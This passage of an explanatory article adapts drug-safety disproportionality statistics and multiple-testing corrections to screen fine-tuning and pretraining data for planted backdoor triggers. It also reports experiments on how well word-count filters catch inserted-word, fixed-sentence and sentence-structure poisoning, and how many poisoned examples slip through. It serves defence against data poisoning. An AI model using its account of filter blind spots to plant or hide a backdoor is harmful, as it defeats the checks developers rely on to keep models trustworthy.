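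Suppose the fitted prior puts 99% of pairs in an ordinary component, a gamma distribution with mean 1 (α = β = 4), and 1% in a second gamma distribution with mean 10 (α = 1, β = 0.1). For phrase A, 50 refusals are extremely unlikely under the ordinary component, so nearly all the weight shifts to the second. The EBGM is about 39 and the EB05 about 31. For phrase B, the ordinary component keeps 62% of the weight. The EBGM is 3.7 and the EB05 is about 0.7, well below the usual threshold of 2.

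*Data Mining at FDA*, a white paper from the US drug regulator, plots the effect on the agency's own reports. A raw ratio of 10,000 based on one report shrinks to nearly 1. To score above 5, a pair with two reports needed a raw ratio of about 10,000, a pair with ten reports about 100, and a pair with twenty about 10.

The scores shrink towards a value that depends on the data. In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, Brown, Petronis and colleagues (2013) applied the method to records from nine American health plans. The average ratio was about 1.5, and they doubted whether shrinking towards such a value was justified. In text, leftover copies or an uneven classifier could also raise the average, so a screener should check the fitted prior before trusting the scores.

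Shrinkage also lowers the scores of some genuine associations. This effect is small for a fixed trigger phrase, because shrunken and plain measures tend to perform alike from about five reports, according to CIOMS, and the fine-tuning attacks of Souly and colleagues needed tens of poisoned examples.

### The z-score from text research

Researchers who look for misleading words in labelled datasets mostly use a z-score. Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, write it for a word found in f examples as:

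z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

p̂ is the share of examples containing the phrase that carry the target label, and p₀ is that label's share of the whole dataset. Phrase A has p̂ = 0.83 and p₀ = 0.02, which gives a z-score of about 45. Phrase B has a z-score of 9.9.

This is a disproportionality measure under another name. Since f is a + b and f × p₀ is the expected count E, multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by f gives:

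z = (a − E) / √(E(1 − p₀))

The z-score uses the same observed and expected counts as the information component, but it subtracts one from the other instead of dividing them, then divides the difference by the size of a typical chance deviation. If the phrase occurs in only a small part of the dataset, the square of the z-score is almost exactly the chi-squared statistic in Evans and colleagues' criteria. So when He and colleagues screened poisoned datasets with word-label z-scores, they were testing a method closely related to the one used in drug safety. The shrunken measures have not been tested in this way.

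The z-score ranks the trigger above the accident, but a score of 9.9 greatly overstates the evidence against phrase B. The usual conversion from z to a p-value assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly when the expected count is 0.04. The exact chance that two random examples are both refusals is 0.02², or 1 in 2,500. Among 100,000 harmless phrases that each occur exactly twice, about 40 would score 9.9 by chance.

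Very common words cause the opposite problem. A word that appears in 20,000 of the 50,000 examples, with 480 refusals among them when 400 are expected by chance, has a z-score of 4 but a ratio of only 1.2. Gardner and colleagues saw this in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The two highest-scoring words for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

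Models learn such leanings. When Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words, it assigned the associated SNLI label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for high-scoring words than for low-scoring ones. They wanted to find every word that biases a model, and a z-score suits that aim. Someone screening for backdoors wants to find the few phrases that were planted, and can rank common words lower by requiring a high shrunken ratio as well as a high z-score.

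### Log-odds with a prior

Political scientists needed a way to find words that distinguish one party's speeches from the other's without filling the list with either rare names or "the". Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compare the log-odds of each word in the two collections after adding prior counts, which usually come from a large background corpus. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads a fixed total of imaginary words over the vocabulary. In a version that counts examples instead of words, the difference for a phrase is:

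δ = ln[(a + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − b − α)]

There are n₁ refusals and n₂ other examples, α is the prior count for the phrase, and α₀ is the size of the prior. Without the prior, δ is the logarithm of the reporting odds ratio. The final score is δ divided by its approximate standard deviation, √(1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)).

Suppose the prior amounts to 500 examples in which each phrase is as common as in the whole dataset, so α is 0.6 for phrase A and 0.02 for phrase B. The raw differences are 5.1 for phrase A and 8.1 for phrase B, so the accidental phrase again ranks higher. Dividing by the standard deviation gives phrase A a score of 15 and phrase B a score of 1.1. Most of the correction comes from the standard deviation, which is very large for a phrase that never occurs outside refusals and has almost no prior count.

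| Measure | Phrase A (trigger) | Phrase B (accident) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Proportional reporting ratio | 44 | 50 |
| Reporting odds ratio | 258 | Infinite |
| Information component | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Shrunken information component | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Gamma-Poisson score (EBGM, invented prior) | 39 | 3.7 |
| Label z-score | 45 | 9.9 |
| Log-odds score with a prior | 15 | 1.1 |

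### How an innocent association hides a trigger

Each of these measures compares a phrase with the rest of the dataset. If a harmless phrase accounts for most of the refusals, it raises the background rate and can hide a weaker association, an effect drug-safety specialists call masking.

*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) shows this in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of nearly 40 million reports. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are known to cause a muscle breakdown called rhabdomyolysis and appear in 43% of all reports of it. In 2003 the antidepressant venlafaxine had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis against 23 expected, which looked reassuring. The team then deleted the reports that paired statins with rhabdomyolysis and recalculated. Venlafaxine now had 14 reports against 6 expected. Without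 the deletion, the analysis did not show the association until 2010.

The same remedy works on the invented fine-tuning set. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 refusals answer requests about explosives, and an attacker has used "by the way" as a trigger. That phrase occurs in 2,000 examples, 40 of them refusals, which is exactly what chance predicts, so its shrunken IC is 0. If the screener sets aside the 900 explosives refusals, 100 refusals remain among 49,100 examples. The expected count for "by the way" falls to about 4 and its shrunken IC rises to 3.1. (This assumes that none of the 900 contains the phrase.)

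The screener removes these examples only from the count. Someone should read a sample of them first, because the strongest association in the dataset may be the attack. Each removal changes the scores, and another harmless association may then score highest, so this can take several rounds.

Adding irrelevant data has the reverse effect, which Fusaroli and colleagues call background dilution. Suppose "can you help" occurs in 5,000 of the 50,000 examples, and 100 of those 5,000 are refusals, which matches the expected count. If the team merges in 450,000 files of computer code that contain neither the phrase nor any refusals, the expected count drops to 10. The actual count is still 100, so the phrase now looks ten times too common among refusals. To avoid this, the team needs separate tables for chat data and code.

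### Associations with an innocent cause

In *How to perform better disproportionality analyses*, a podcast episode from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, Fusaroli compares a high score to a fire alarm, which things other than fire can set off. In text, the most common other cause of a high score is probably topic, as with "segmentation fault" on the programming forum. Statisticians call this confounding. In VigiBase, for example, the polio vaccine has 36 reports of stunted growth against 11 expected. Small children receive the vaccine, and doctors also monitor their growth. Among children under two, there are 34 reports against 31 expected.

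Strata correct for this. For the odds ratio, the standard Mantel–Haenszel formula pools their separate tables:

stratified ROR = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n)

The sums run over the strata, and n is the number of documents in each stratum. The "segmentation fault" example has a crude odds ratio of 9.2 and a stratified odds ratio of 1.01. The gamma-Poisson shrinker instead sums the expected counts across the strata to get E.

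Confounding can also hide a real association. Finasteride, a drug taken mostly by men, has 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, which is unremarkable. Among men alone, there are 47 reports against 1 expected. A trigger for refusals planted mainly in recipes, where refusals are rare, could look equally unremarkable if the rest of the dataset contains many refusals.

A regression gives an odds ratio directly if the screener includes the phrase as a predictor, instead of leaving it out to get an expected count. In a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of the behaviour, a phrase with coefficient β has an odds ratio of e^β with the other properties held fixed. The model can also include other phrases, which helps with innocent bystanders, such as a polite phrase that scores highly only because it often appears next to a trigger. Similarly, the blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide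 has a slight excess of cough reports (512 against 455 expected) because doctors often prescribe it with ACE inhibitors, which do cause coughing. Without the reports that mention ACE inhibitors, the excess disappears. Regression can't separate phrases that always occur together, such as "tell me seriously" and "me seriously", and it gives phrase B an infinite coefficient unless a penalty shrinks it.

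For drug reports, Fusaroli and colleagues often prefer subgroup analysis to regression because so much patient information is missing. Text datasets have less of this problem when they record the source of every document. Topic labels are less reliable because they usually come from a classifier, and wrong labels leave some confounding.

Too much adjustment can remove a real signal. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is known to harm the heart, and VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected. Among serious reports only, there are 261 against 291 expected. Heart failure and the cancer being treated both make a report more likely to count as serious, so using only serious reports distorts the comparison. Stratifying text by a quality score for the whole document would create a similar problem. Gibberish lowers the score, and an odd trigger may lower it too. Gibberish is common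 in the low-quality group anyway, so the trigger no longer stands out there. Scoring only the text before the phrase avoids this.

A phrase can score highly because it is part of the behaviour itself. "I'm sorry, but I can't" would top any table of phrases scored against refusals. Counting phrases only in the user's request removes it. Drug-safety data has a similar problem. Lanadelumab treats hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, and has 1,707 reports of that disorder against 0.6 expected, because reporters recorded the reason for the treatment as a side effect.

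The score also depends on how broadly the screener defines the behaviour. Reports on the psoriasis drug efalizumab show no clear excess of nerve damage overall (23 reports against 16 expected), but they do show one for a particular kind, demyelinating polyneuropathy (10 against 2). Similarly, an attacker's refusals may share unusual wording, and a table that counts all refusals would dilute them. But narrow categories can split a real cluster into groups too small to notice, so it makes sense to score both broad and narrow versions of each behaviour.

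### Choosing a measure

Nobody appears to have compared all these measures on the same poisoned text, so the choice rests mainly on how the formulas behave.

For a fine-tuning set with a rare behaviour, such as refusals or a switch of language, the shrunken information component is a good default. It takes one line of code, and ranking by the lower end of its interval keeps coincidences like phrase B far down the list. The gamma-Poisson shrinker is better suited to corpora with millions of pairs, because it needs many pairs to estimate its prior. *openEBGM* (Canida and Ihrie, 2017) is a free R implementation that includes stratification. According to its documentation, it can handle any data in which two items occur together, so a screener could load phrase counts without changing the code.

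When two labels are equally common, a different score is needed because the ratio of observed to expected can't exceed 2, and a perfect trigger scores only slightly higher than an ordinary positive word. Suppose "tell me seriously" appears in 181 of 3,620 positive reviews and in none of 3,620 negative ones. Its z-score is 13. If "great" appears in 2,000 reviews, 80% of them positive, its z-score is 27, so it ranks above the trigger. The lower end of the odds ratio's confidence interval ranks them correctly, at about 24 for the trigger (after adding 0.5 to each count) and 5.6 for "great". The z-score does have a track record on poisoned data, but a screener who uses it alone should expect to read past many ordinary words.

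The PRR and the ROR are also preferable when the trigger may account for most of the behaviour. If 900 of the 1,000 refusals contained the trigger, and it occurred nowhere else, the expected count would be 18 and the ratio of observed to expected would be only 50, the same as for phrase B. The PRR would be 491 because, as the FDA notes, it leaves the phrase's own examples out of the comparison. The log-odds score is the natural choice for a screener who has no marked behaviour and can only compare the dataset with a reference corpus, since Monroe and colleagues designed it to compare two collections.

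## Setting the alarm when millions of phrases are tested

When 2% of examples are refusals, a harmless phrase that occurs twice, like phrase B, has a 0.0004 probability of appearing only in refusals. That pattern would be good evidence if the screener had tested only this phrase. But among a million such phrases, about 400 will appear only in refusals by chance. The alarm threshold therefore has to depend on how many phrases the screener tests.

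Park, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods*, measured how often false alarms occur without such a correction. They simulated 1,000 drug-safety databases of 300,000 reports each, with no real link between any drug and any of 300 adverse events, and checked one drug in each. One rule flags a drug-event pair if the lower end of the interval around its proportional reporting ratio is above 2. It raised at least one false alarm in 99.9% of the databases. The gamma-Poisson shrinker with its usual threshold raised none in any database. A tree-based scan statistic, which compares the highest score with the highest that chance would give, raised a false alarm in 5.2% of them, close to its 5% target.

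Strict methods also miss more real signals. Park and colleagues ran another simulation in which 3% of the adverse events were between 1.2 and 4 times as common as normal. The reporting-ratio rule found 32% of these, the scan statistic 11% and the shrinker 0.5%. But 96% of the scan statistic's alarms were real, compared with 32% of the reporting-ratio rule's. A trigger is usually tied to its behaviour far more strongly than these events were to their drugs, so a strict threshold would miss a smaller share of triggers.

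### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of one or more false alarms in the whole screen. The screener chooses that limit, α, divides it by the number of tests, m, and flags a phrase only if its p-value is at most α / m. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

With 10 million phrases and an overall false-alarm chance of 1%, the p-value limit for each phrase is one in a billion. The rarer the behaviour, the fewer documents a phrase needs to meet that limit. If half of all documents show the behaviour, as with the label "positive" in a balanced set of reviews, a phrase found in n documents that all show it has a p-value of 0.5ⁿ. That is 1.9 in a billion for 29 documents and 0.93 in a billion for 30, so the phrase needs 30. If only 1% of documents show the behaviour, the p-value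 is 10 in a billion for four documents and 0.1 in a billion for five, so five are enough.

A trigger can set off the alarm even if some of the documents containing it are clean. If a phrase occurs in 100 documents and the base rate of the behaviour is 50%, 80 of them must show the behaviour to set off the alarm, compared with the 50 expected by chance. If the base rate is 1%, 12 must show it, compared with the 1 expected by chance.

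Known attacks usually exceed these numbers. The 181 film reviews that Raghuram and colleagues poisoned were all positive. If half the reviews in a dataset are positive, the chance that 181 chosen at random would all be positive is about 3 × 10^−55. The German backdoor of Souly and colleagues needed 20 to 90 examples, and switches into German are rare enough in most English datasets that about five examples would stand out.

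Extra tests also add little to the number of documents required. If the screener tests each of the 10 million phrases against five behaviours, with and without strata, that makes 100 million tests and a limit of one in 10 billion. The required number of documents rises from 30 to 34 at a base rate of one half and stays at five at a base rate of 1%. The screener has to count all these tests in m, as well as any reruns after setting aside a phrase that masks others.

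Some phrases are too rare to pass, whatever their documents contain. At a base rate of 1%, for example, a phrase in four documents can't reach a p-value of one in a billion. A correction by the statistician Robert Tarone leaves such phrases out of the count of tests, as Llinares-López, Papaxanthos and colleagues (2015) explain in *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data*. The screener looks for the highest limit that, multiplied by the number of phrases able to reach it, is no more than α.

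Suppose only 800,000 of the 10 million phrases occur in four or more documents. If the screener tests only those, the limit becomes 0.01 / 800,000, or 12.5 in a billion, and four documents are now enough to raise an alarm. The screener may leave out a phrase because few documents contain it, but not because few of those documents show the behaviour, since that would mean choosing the tests after seeing their results.

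### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the expected share of false alarms among flagged results, instead of the chance of even one false alarm. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the phrase in position k a limit of k × q / m, where q is the false discovery rate that the screener will accept.
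3. Find the last phrase in the list with a p-value at or below its own limit.
4. Flag that phrase and all the phrases before it.

Here are both methods on an invented list of ten phrases, with α and q set at 5%.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
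| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Neither |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| 7 to 10 | 0.27, 0.44, 0.68, 0.91 | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 | Neither |

The third phrase is above its own limit, but the procedure still flags it because the fourth phrase is within its limit.

If every association in a dataset is due to chance, any alarm is false, and the false discovery rate equals the probability of at least one false alarm. The procedure sets a lower bar for alarms when the dataset contains real associations. This is a drawback when screening for backdoors, because nearly all real associations in text are unrelated to poisoning.

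Suppose 2,000 of the 10 million phrases accompany refusals for ordinary reasons such as topic, and all have tiny p-values. With q at 1%, the p-value limit rises to about two in a million, so about 20 other phrases pass by chance. Those 20 are only 1% of the flagged phrases, which matches q. But once a reviewer has dismissed the 2,000 phrases with ordinary explanations, almost everything left on the list is there by chance.

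In this example, the more lenient limit reduces the number of documents needed from 30 to 19 at a base rate of one half, and from five to three at 1%. It is worth using if the screener fears a very small attack on a dataset with balanced labels. For rarer behaviours, the Bonferroni limit already requires so few documents that a more lenient limit helps little.

### Exact tests for small counts

Both corrections depend on accurate p-values far below one in a million, and the usual conversion from a z-score doesn't give them. An exact test adds up the probabilities of the observed count and every higher one. If x documents contain the phrase and a share p of all documents show the behaviour, the binomial distribution gives the probability that exactly k of the x show it:

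P(k) = C(x, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(x − k)

C(x, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from x. The table compares the exact result with the bell-curve approximation.

| Base rate | Documents with the phrase | Of those, with the behaviour | z-score | p-value from the z-score | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 10^−23 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 5 | 3 | 13.3 | 10^−40 | 0.00001 |
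| 1% | 100 | 12 | 11.1 | 10^−28 | 5 × 10^−10 |
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 6.0 | 10^−9 | 6 × 10^−10 |

The approximation does the most damage in the first row. A phrase that occurs once, in a document with the behaviour, passes the Bonferroni limit by a factor of 10^14 if the screener uses the z-score. Among 5 million phrases that occur only once, about 50,000 would pass this way. The approximation is good enough in the last row, where the expected count is 50.

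Dunning's *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* warned text researchers about this problem and noted that rare events make up a large part of real text. It recommended likelihood ratio tests, which compare how well two explanations fit the counts. For the single document in the first row, such a test gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is too small by a factor of four but much closer to the correct value than 10^−23.

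Fisher's exact test is the safer choice when the phrase accounts for a large part of the behaviour. It takes as fixed the number of documents with the phrase (x), the number with the behaviour (n) and the total (N):

P(k) = C(n, k) · C(N − n, x − k) / C(N, x)

Suppose 10 of 100 documents show the behaviour, and a phrase occurs in five of those 10 and nowhere else. The binomial formula gives a p-value of 10 in a million, and Fisher's test gives 3.3 in a million. In a large corpus, the two p-values are almost identical for most phrases. Both methods assume that documents are independent, so they underestimate chance variation when related documents share phrases and behaviour.

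### Overlapping phrases

A ten-word sentence contains 55 word sequences of one to ten words. If someone pastes the sentence into 40 documents, most of the longer sequences will have identical counts, so one coincidence could produce dozens of alarms. The Bonferroni correction still limits the probability of getting any false alarms, but it is stricter than necessary because it counts each of these sequences as a separate chance of a false alarm.

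*Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2015), from the same group as the work on stratified data, measures how much stricter Tarone's correction is than intended. The patterns tested were sets of items and fragments of chemical structures, which overlap much as phrases do. The allowed chance of any false alarm was 5%, but with Tarone's correction the real chance was between a half and a hundredth of that, depending on the dataset.

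Even a limit 100 times looser would only reduce the number of documents a phrase needs from 30 to 24 at a base rate of one half, or from five to four at 1%.

Overlap is a bigger problem for Benjamini–Hochberg. Its original guarantee assumes independent tests, and a single pasted sentence can add dozens of flags that loosen the limit for every other phrase. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers any kind of dependence by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 17 for 10 million tests. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023) uses it as an alternative to Bonferroni that loses less statistical power. With this version, a phrase at a base rate of one half in the example with 2,000 topical phrases would need about 23 documents instead of 19.

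### Shuffling the marks

Permutation accounts for overlap directly and works with any score, including shrunken scores that have no p-value of their own. The screener follows these steps.

1. Score every phrase in the real dataset.
2. Shuffle the behaviour marks among the documents within each stratum, leaving the text alone.
3. Score every phrase again and record only the highest score.
4. Repeat the last two steps 999 times.
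5. For each phrase, count the shuffles with a highest score at least as large as the phrase's real score. Add 1 and divide by 1,000 to get a p-value corrected for all the phrases at once.

Shuffling breaks any link between phrases and behaviour, but each document keeps all its words, so the scores of overlapping phrases stay correlated. If a phrase scores 4.5 and none of the 999 shuffles produces a score that high, its corrected p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 shuffles. If another phrase scores 2.7 and 37 shuffles produce a score at least that high, its corrected p-value is 0.038, which is not significant at the 1% level.

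The score has to handle rare phrases well. With the plain ratio of observed to expected counts, a phrase that occurs only once, in a refusal, gets the highest possible score. Almost every shuffle of a large dataset will contain such a phrase, so even a perfect trigger could only tie with it. The lower end of the shrunken information component avoids this problem, as does the p-value from Fisher's test if we record the smallest value from each shuffle instead of the highest.

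Llinares López and colleagues conclude that 10,000 shuffles are the safest choice, but that 1,000 may be enough when time is short. With 999 shuffles, an estimated p-value of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a phrase close to the threshold may pass it in one run but not in the next.

Dame and colleagues applied the same idea to 10,044 drug reports from the Veneto region of Italy, covering 12 drugs and 175 adverse events in six groups. A report may list several related events, so they kept each report's events together and reassigned the whole set to the drugs on another report. After each of 4,000 shuffles, they recorded the highest reporting ratio for any drug and event group. Their method flagged 245 drug–event pairs, including all 15 that the gamma-Poisson shrinker flagged. But the shrinker's flagging rule was stricter, and nobody knows how many of the other 230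 pairs are genuine. A screener testing several behaviours should likewise keep each document's marks together when shuffling.

### Why the shuffle needs strata

Shuffling assumes that, if the corpus contains no trigger, every document in a stratum is equally likely to have the behaviour. Without strata, this assumption would be false for a corpus with many different sources.

Llinares-López and colleagues show how much this can matter in their study of stratified data. They used 214,051 genetic variants to look for stretches of DNA associated with three traits of a small plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*. When they accounted for where each plant came from, the number of significant stretches fell from 1,069 to 73 for one trait, from 26 to 2 for another and from 20 to 8 for the third, so most of the original findings were apparently due to differences in the plants' geographic origins.

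They used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the tables from all strata into one statistic:

T = [Σ(a − E)]² / Σ γ(1 − γ) · x · (1 − x / n)

Within each stratum, n is the number of documents, x is the number with the phrase, γ is the share with the behaviour, a is the observed number with both, and E = γx is the expected number with both. For a harmless phrase, T is rarely above 4. In the invented corpus with the programming forum, "segmentation fault" has a T of 596 when the screener treats the corpus as a single stratum, and 0.01 when the forum is its own stratum. Shuffling marks across the whole corpus, and then only within each source, would give the same contrast.

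Shuffling marks within strata can still raise false alarms and miss triggers. Suppose one forum member writes 40 posts in an odd notation that the classifier marks as gibberish, and signs each one with the same motto. Shuffling individual marks within the forum scatters those 40, so the motto looks impossible to explain by chance. To avoid this false alarm, the screener would have to move each member's marks as a block. If a website contains only poisoned documents, shuffling marks within it changes nothing, so the shuffle misses the trigger, as stratified expected counts do. The screener should therefore also run the shuffle without strata.

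### What shuffling costs

Running the shuffles takes very little computing time for a fine-tuning set. If 50,000 examples have 200 tokens each, there are about 50 million pairs of phrase and document, counting phrases of up to five tokens. For each pair, the computer looks up the document's mark in each of 999 shuffles. At a billion lookups a second, that takes under a minute.

The same calculation for a corpus of 260 billion tokens gives about 1.3 trillion pairs. One processor core would need about 15 days, and 100 cores would need under four hours if the work divides evenly. Storing 1,000 sets of marks for 260 million documents takes about 32 gigabytes at one bit per mark. These figures are rough, and more complicated scores would take longer. Dame and colleagues needed 1 hour and 40 minutes on a laptop for 4,000 shuffles of a tiny dataset.

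Llinares López and colleagues also save time by processing each pattern once for all the shuffles, instead of restarting the search for every shuffle. With this and other improvements, their program ran up to about 1,000 times faster than an earlier one. A screener can also skip shuffling and calculate how much one phrase's count would vary. *Hypothesis testing at the extremes* (2014) works out the mean, variance and higher moments of the shuffled count within each stratum, and combines them across strata. The resulting p-value for each phrase still needs a Bonferroni correction.

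### Holding back data for confirmation

A screener may make choices after seeing the results, such as trying new strata or redefining a refusal. Splitting the data accounts for these choices, which no multiple-testing correction does. The screener explores one half freely, draws up a list of suspect phrases, and tests only those on the other half.

The second test can be much more lenient. With 200 suspects and an overall error of 1%, the Bonferroni limit is one in 20,000 for each suspect. At a base rate of one half, 15 documents that all show the behaviour are enough, and at 1% three are enough. A trigger in 50 documents would appear in about 25 in each half. The screener has to remove near-copies before splitting the data, or copies of the same text will end up in both halves and the second test won't be independent of the first.

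Dame and colleagues compared three ways to split drug data into two parts. Assigning whole drug–event pairs at random left some drugs or events missing from one part. Stratified splitting divided the individual reports. Data thinning divided each pair's count by giving every report in it a fixed chance of going to the first part. A model fitted to the first part, which held 70% of the data, then predicted whether a pair had any reports in the second. It was right 94.5% of the time with thinning or stratified splitting, and 88.3% with random assignment of pairs. This measures how well the model predicts counts, so it is only indirect evidence that splitting removes false signals.

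Text comes as individual documents, so stratified splitting is the natural choice. Thinning is also less suited to text because it produces independent parts only if the original count follows a Poisson distribution. For the bursty phrase from earlier, with a mean of 100 and a variance of 1,100, the two halves would have a correlation of 0.83, so a chance burst in one half would usually appear in the other. Splitting related documents at random causes the same problem. Keeping whole websites or discussion threads together avoids it, but then a trigger planted on one website appears in only one half and can't be confirmed in the other.

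### Most sound alarms are harmless

All of these methods guard against false alarms caused by chance, but they can't be used to distinguish a trigger from a harmless phrase that really does accompany the behaviour. For example, if the screener left out the strata, "segmentation fault" would pass confirmation on a second half of the corpus, because its association with the behaviour is real.

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of labelled sentence pairs, and found that a very large number were associated with a label without any attack, even after a Bonferroni correction at the 1% level. Brown and colleagues found something similar in health-plan records. The gamma-Poisson shrinker flagged 48 associations for four drugs, 23 of which met the strictest threshold, but all 48 were either known side effects or could reasonably be explained by confounding.

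Larger datasets make this worse, because even a slight, harmless association between a word and a label eventually becomes statistically significant. In a balanced dataset, a word whose documents are 51% positive has a z-score of 2 if it occurs in 10,000 documents and 20 if it occurs in a million. A stricter p-value threshold would remove few such words from a large corpus, so the screener also needs a minimum shrunken score.

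Suppose a screen of 10 million phrases flags 2,000 innocent ones in each dataset, all with p-values below one in a billion. Suppose also that one dataset in 100 contains a trigger and that the screen always flags it. Over 100 datasets, reviewers would see about 200,000 innocent phrases and one trigger. The chance that a flagged phrase is a trigger is about 1 in 200,000, despite its tiny p-value.

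Brown and colleagues say that no threshold is correct, and that choosing one means trading off finding more signals against having more of them to investigate. The threshold should therefore depend on the time available for review. In this invented example, a reviewer needs three minutes per phrase to read a few documents.

| Lower end of the information component must exceed | Innocent phrases flagged | Review time | Chance of flagging a trigger, if there is one |
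|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100 hours | 98% |
| 2 | 600 | 30 hours | 95% |
| 4 | 120 | 6 hours | 80% |
| 5 | 30 | 1.5 hours | 45% |

The screener can estimate the second column by running the screen on a similar dataset they trust to be clean. They can estimate the last column by inserting test triggers into a copy of the data and counting how many the screen flags.

A team with 40 hours would choose a threshold of 2. Whether it should ask for more time depends on what the extra hours would find. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 takes 24 more hours and raises the chance of catching a trigger by 15 percentage points. If one dataset in 100 is poisoned, that is 16,000 hours of reading for each additional trigger caught. Lowering it from 2 to 0 would take about 233,000 hours per additional trigger. Few teams would spend that long on a film-review classifier. But if the data comes from an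 untrusted contractor and one dataset in five is likely to be poisoned, the same step would take about 12,000 hours per additional trigger, which might be worthwhile for a model that can run commands on its users' computers.

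## What word-count screening has caught and missed in experiments

To test a screen, researchers poison a dataset themselves, run the screen and count the poisoned examples that remain. Only a few teams have done this with word counts. Their screens worked well when the attack added the same word or sentence to many examples, but much less well when it spread the association over many ordinary words. An attack published in 2026 left almost nothing in the wording that these screens could detect.

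### Inserted words and sentences

In the most detailed test, from 2023, He et al. used four datasets: 67,349 film-review texts (SST-2), 11,916 tweets labelled offensive or not (OLID), 108,000 news items on four topics (AG News), and 100,000 pairs of a question and a sentence that may or may not answer it (QNLI). They poisoned 20% of each training set, using three attacks that also changed the labels of the poisoned examples. One added nonsense words, another added a fixed sentence, and the third rewrote the text in an unusual sentence structure.

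Their filter calculates a z-score for each pair of word and label, then deletes the examples that contain a pair with an extreme score. It needs neither a trained model nor a clean reference corpus. The table gives its miss rate, followed by its false removal rate (the share of clean examples it deletes).

| Dataset | Nonsense words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 24.6% | 1.2% / 26.5% |
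| OLID | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3.9% | 1.2% / 1.1% |
| AG News | 0% / 3.6% | 0% / 5.5% | 25.9% / 12.1% |
| QNLI | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.3% | 0.5% / 2.9% |

The filter found all the inserted words and sentences. It also did surprisingly well in three of the datasets against rewritten sentences, where the trigger was a sentence structure rather than a word. Rewriting text to fit a fixed structure tends to add the same few words, such as "if" and "when", which then become associated with the target label.

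The high false removal rates on SST-2 probably come from deleting examples automatically. The inserted sentence was "I watched this movie", and many clean reviews contain "this" or "movie". A person reading the list of flagged words would spot the sentence and delete only the reviews that contain all of it. Still, losing the data did little harm in these experiments. On unpoisoned datasets, a stricter version of the filter lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

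The attack success rates after filtering need a baseline, because even a model trained on clean data gets some of the altered texts wrong. With the stricter filter, the nonsense-word attack succeeded on 32.8% of the OLID test tweets. A clean model gave the target label to 32.6% of the same tweets, so the filter had removed almost all of the attack's effect. On SST-2, the rate fell from 100% to 9.0%, the same as for a clean model.

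He and colleagues also tried common words as triggers, and the filter worked about as well as with rare ones. That result depends heavily on the amount of poison, because when a fifth of the dataset contains the trigger, even a common word becomes strongly associated with the target label.

When the filter scored pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, it failed against nonsense words, and the attack success rate stayed at 100% on both datasets tested. This is probably because a word inserted at random positions has different neighbours each time, so no pair occurs often enough to stand out. Scoring pairs did work against the fixed sentence. A screener should therefore score both single words and longer sequences.

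Raghuram and colleagues also caught fixed triggers with word counts, in attacks that mostly left the labels correct. Draganov and colleagues ran a word-frequency filter on a published set of poisoned examples that all contain the invented word "BadMagick". The filter removed all the poisoned examples and no clean ones. A language model asked to look for suspicious examples also caught all the poisoned ones, but it removed 6% of the clean data.

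### How many poisoned examples remain

On AG News, word scores alone missed 25.9% of the rewritten articles. He and colleagues then added scores for grammatical patterns, which they obtained with a parser. This stricter version cut the miss rate to 7.2%, but it also deleted 32.1% of the clean articles. About 1,550 of the 21,600 poisoned articles stayed in the training data, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% without any filter.

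The results on QNLI at different poisoning levels show the same thing more clearly. In the table, the filter uses single words and the attack uses sentence structure. The number left in is calculated from the published miss rate. A clean model's rate on these inputs is 3.9%.

| Poisoned examples | Miss rate | Left in | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
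| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 | 87.1% | 4.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 35 | 96.1% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 98.0% | 7.2% |
| 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 99.1% | 19.6% |

The miss rate hardly changes from row to row, but the attack success rate rises with the number of poisoned examples left in. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

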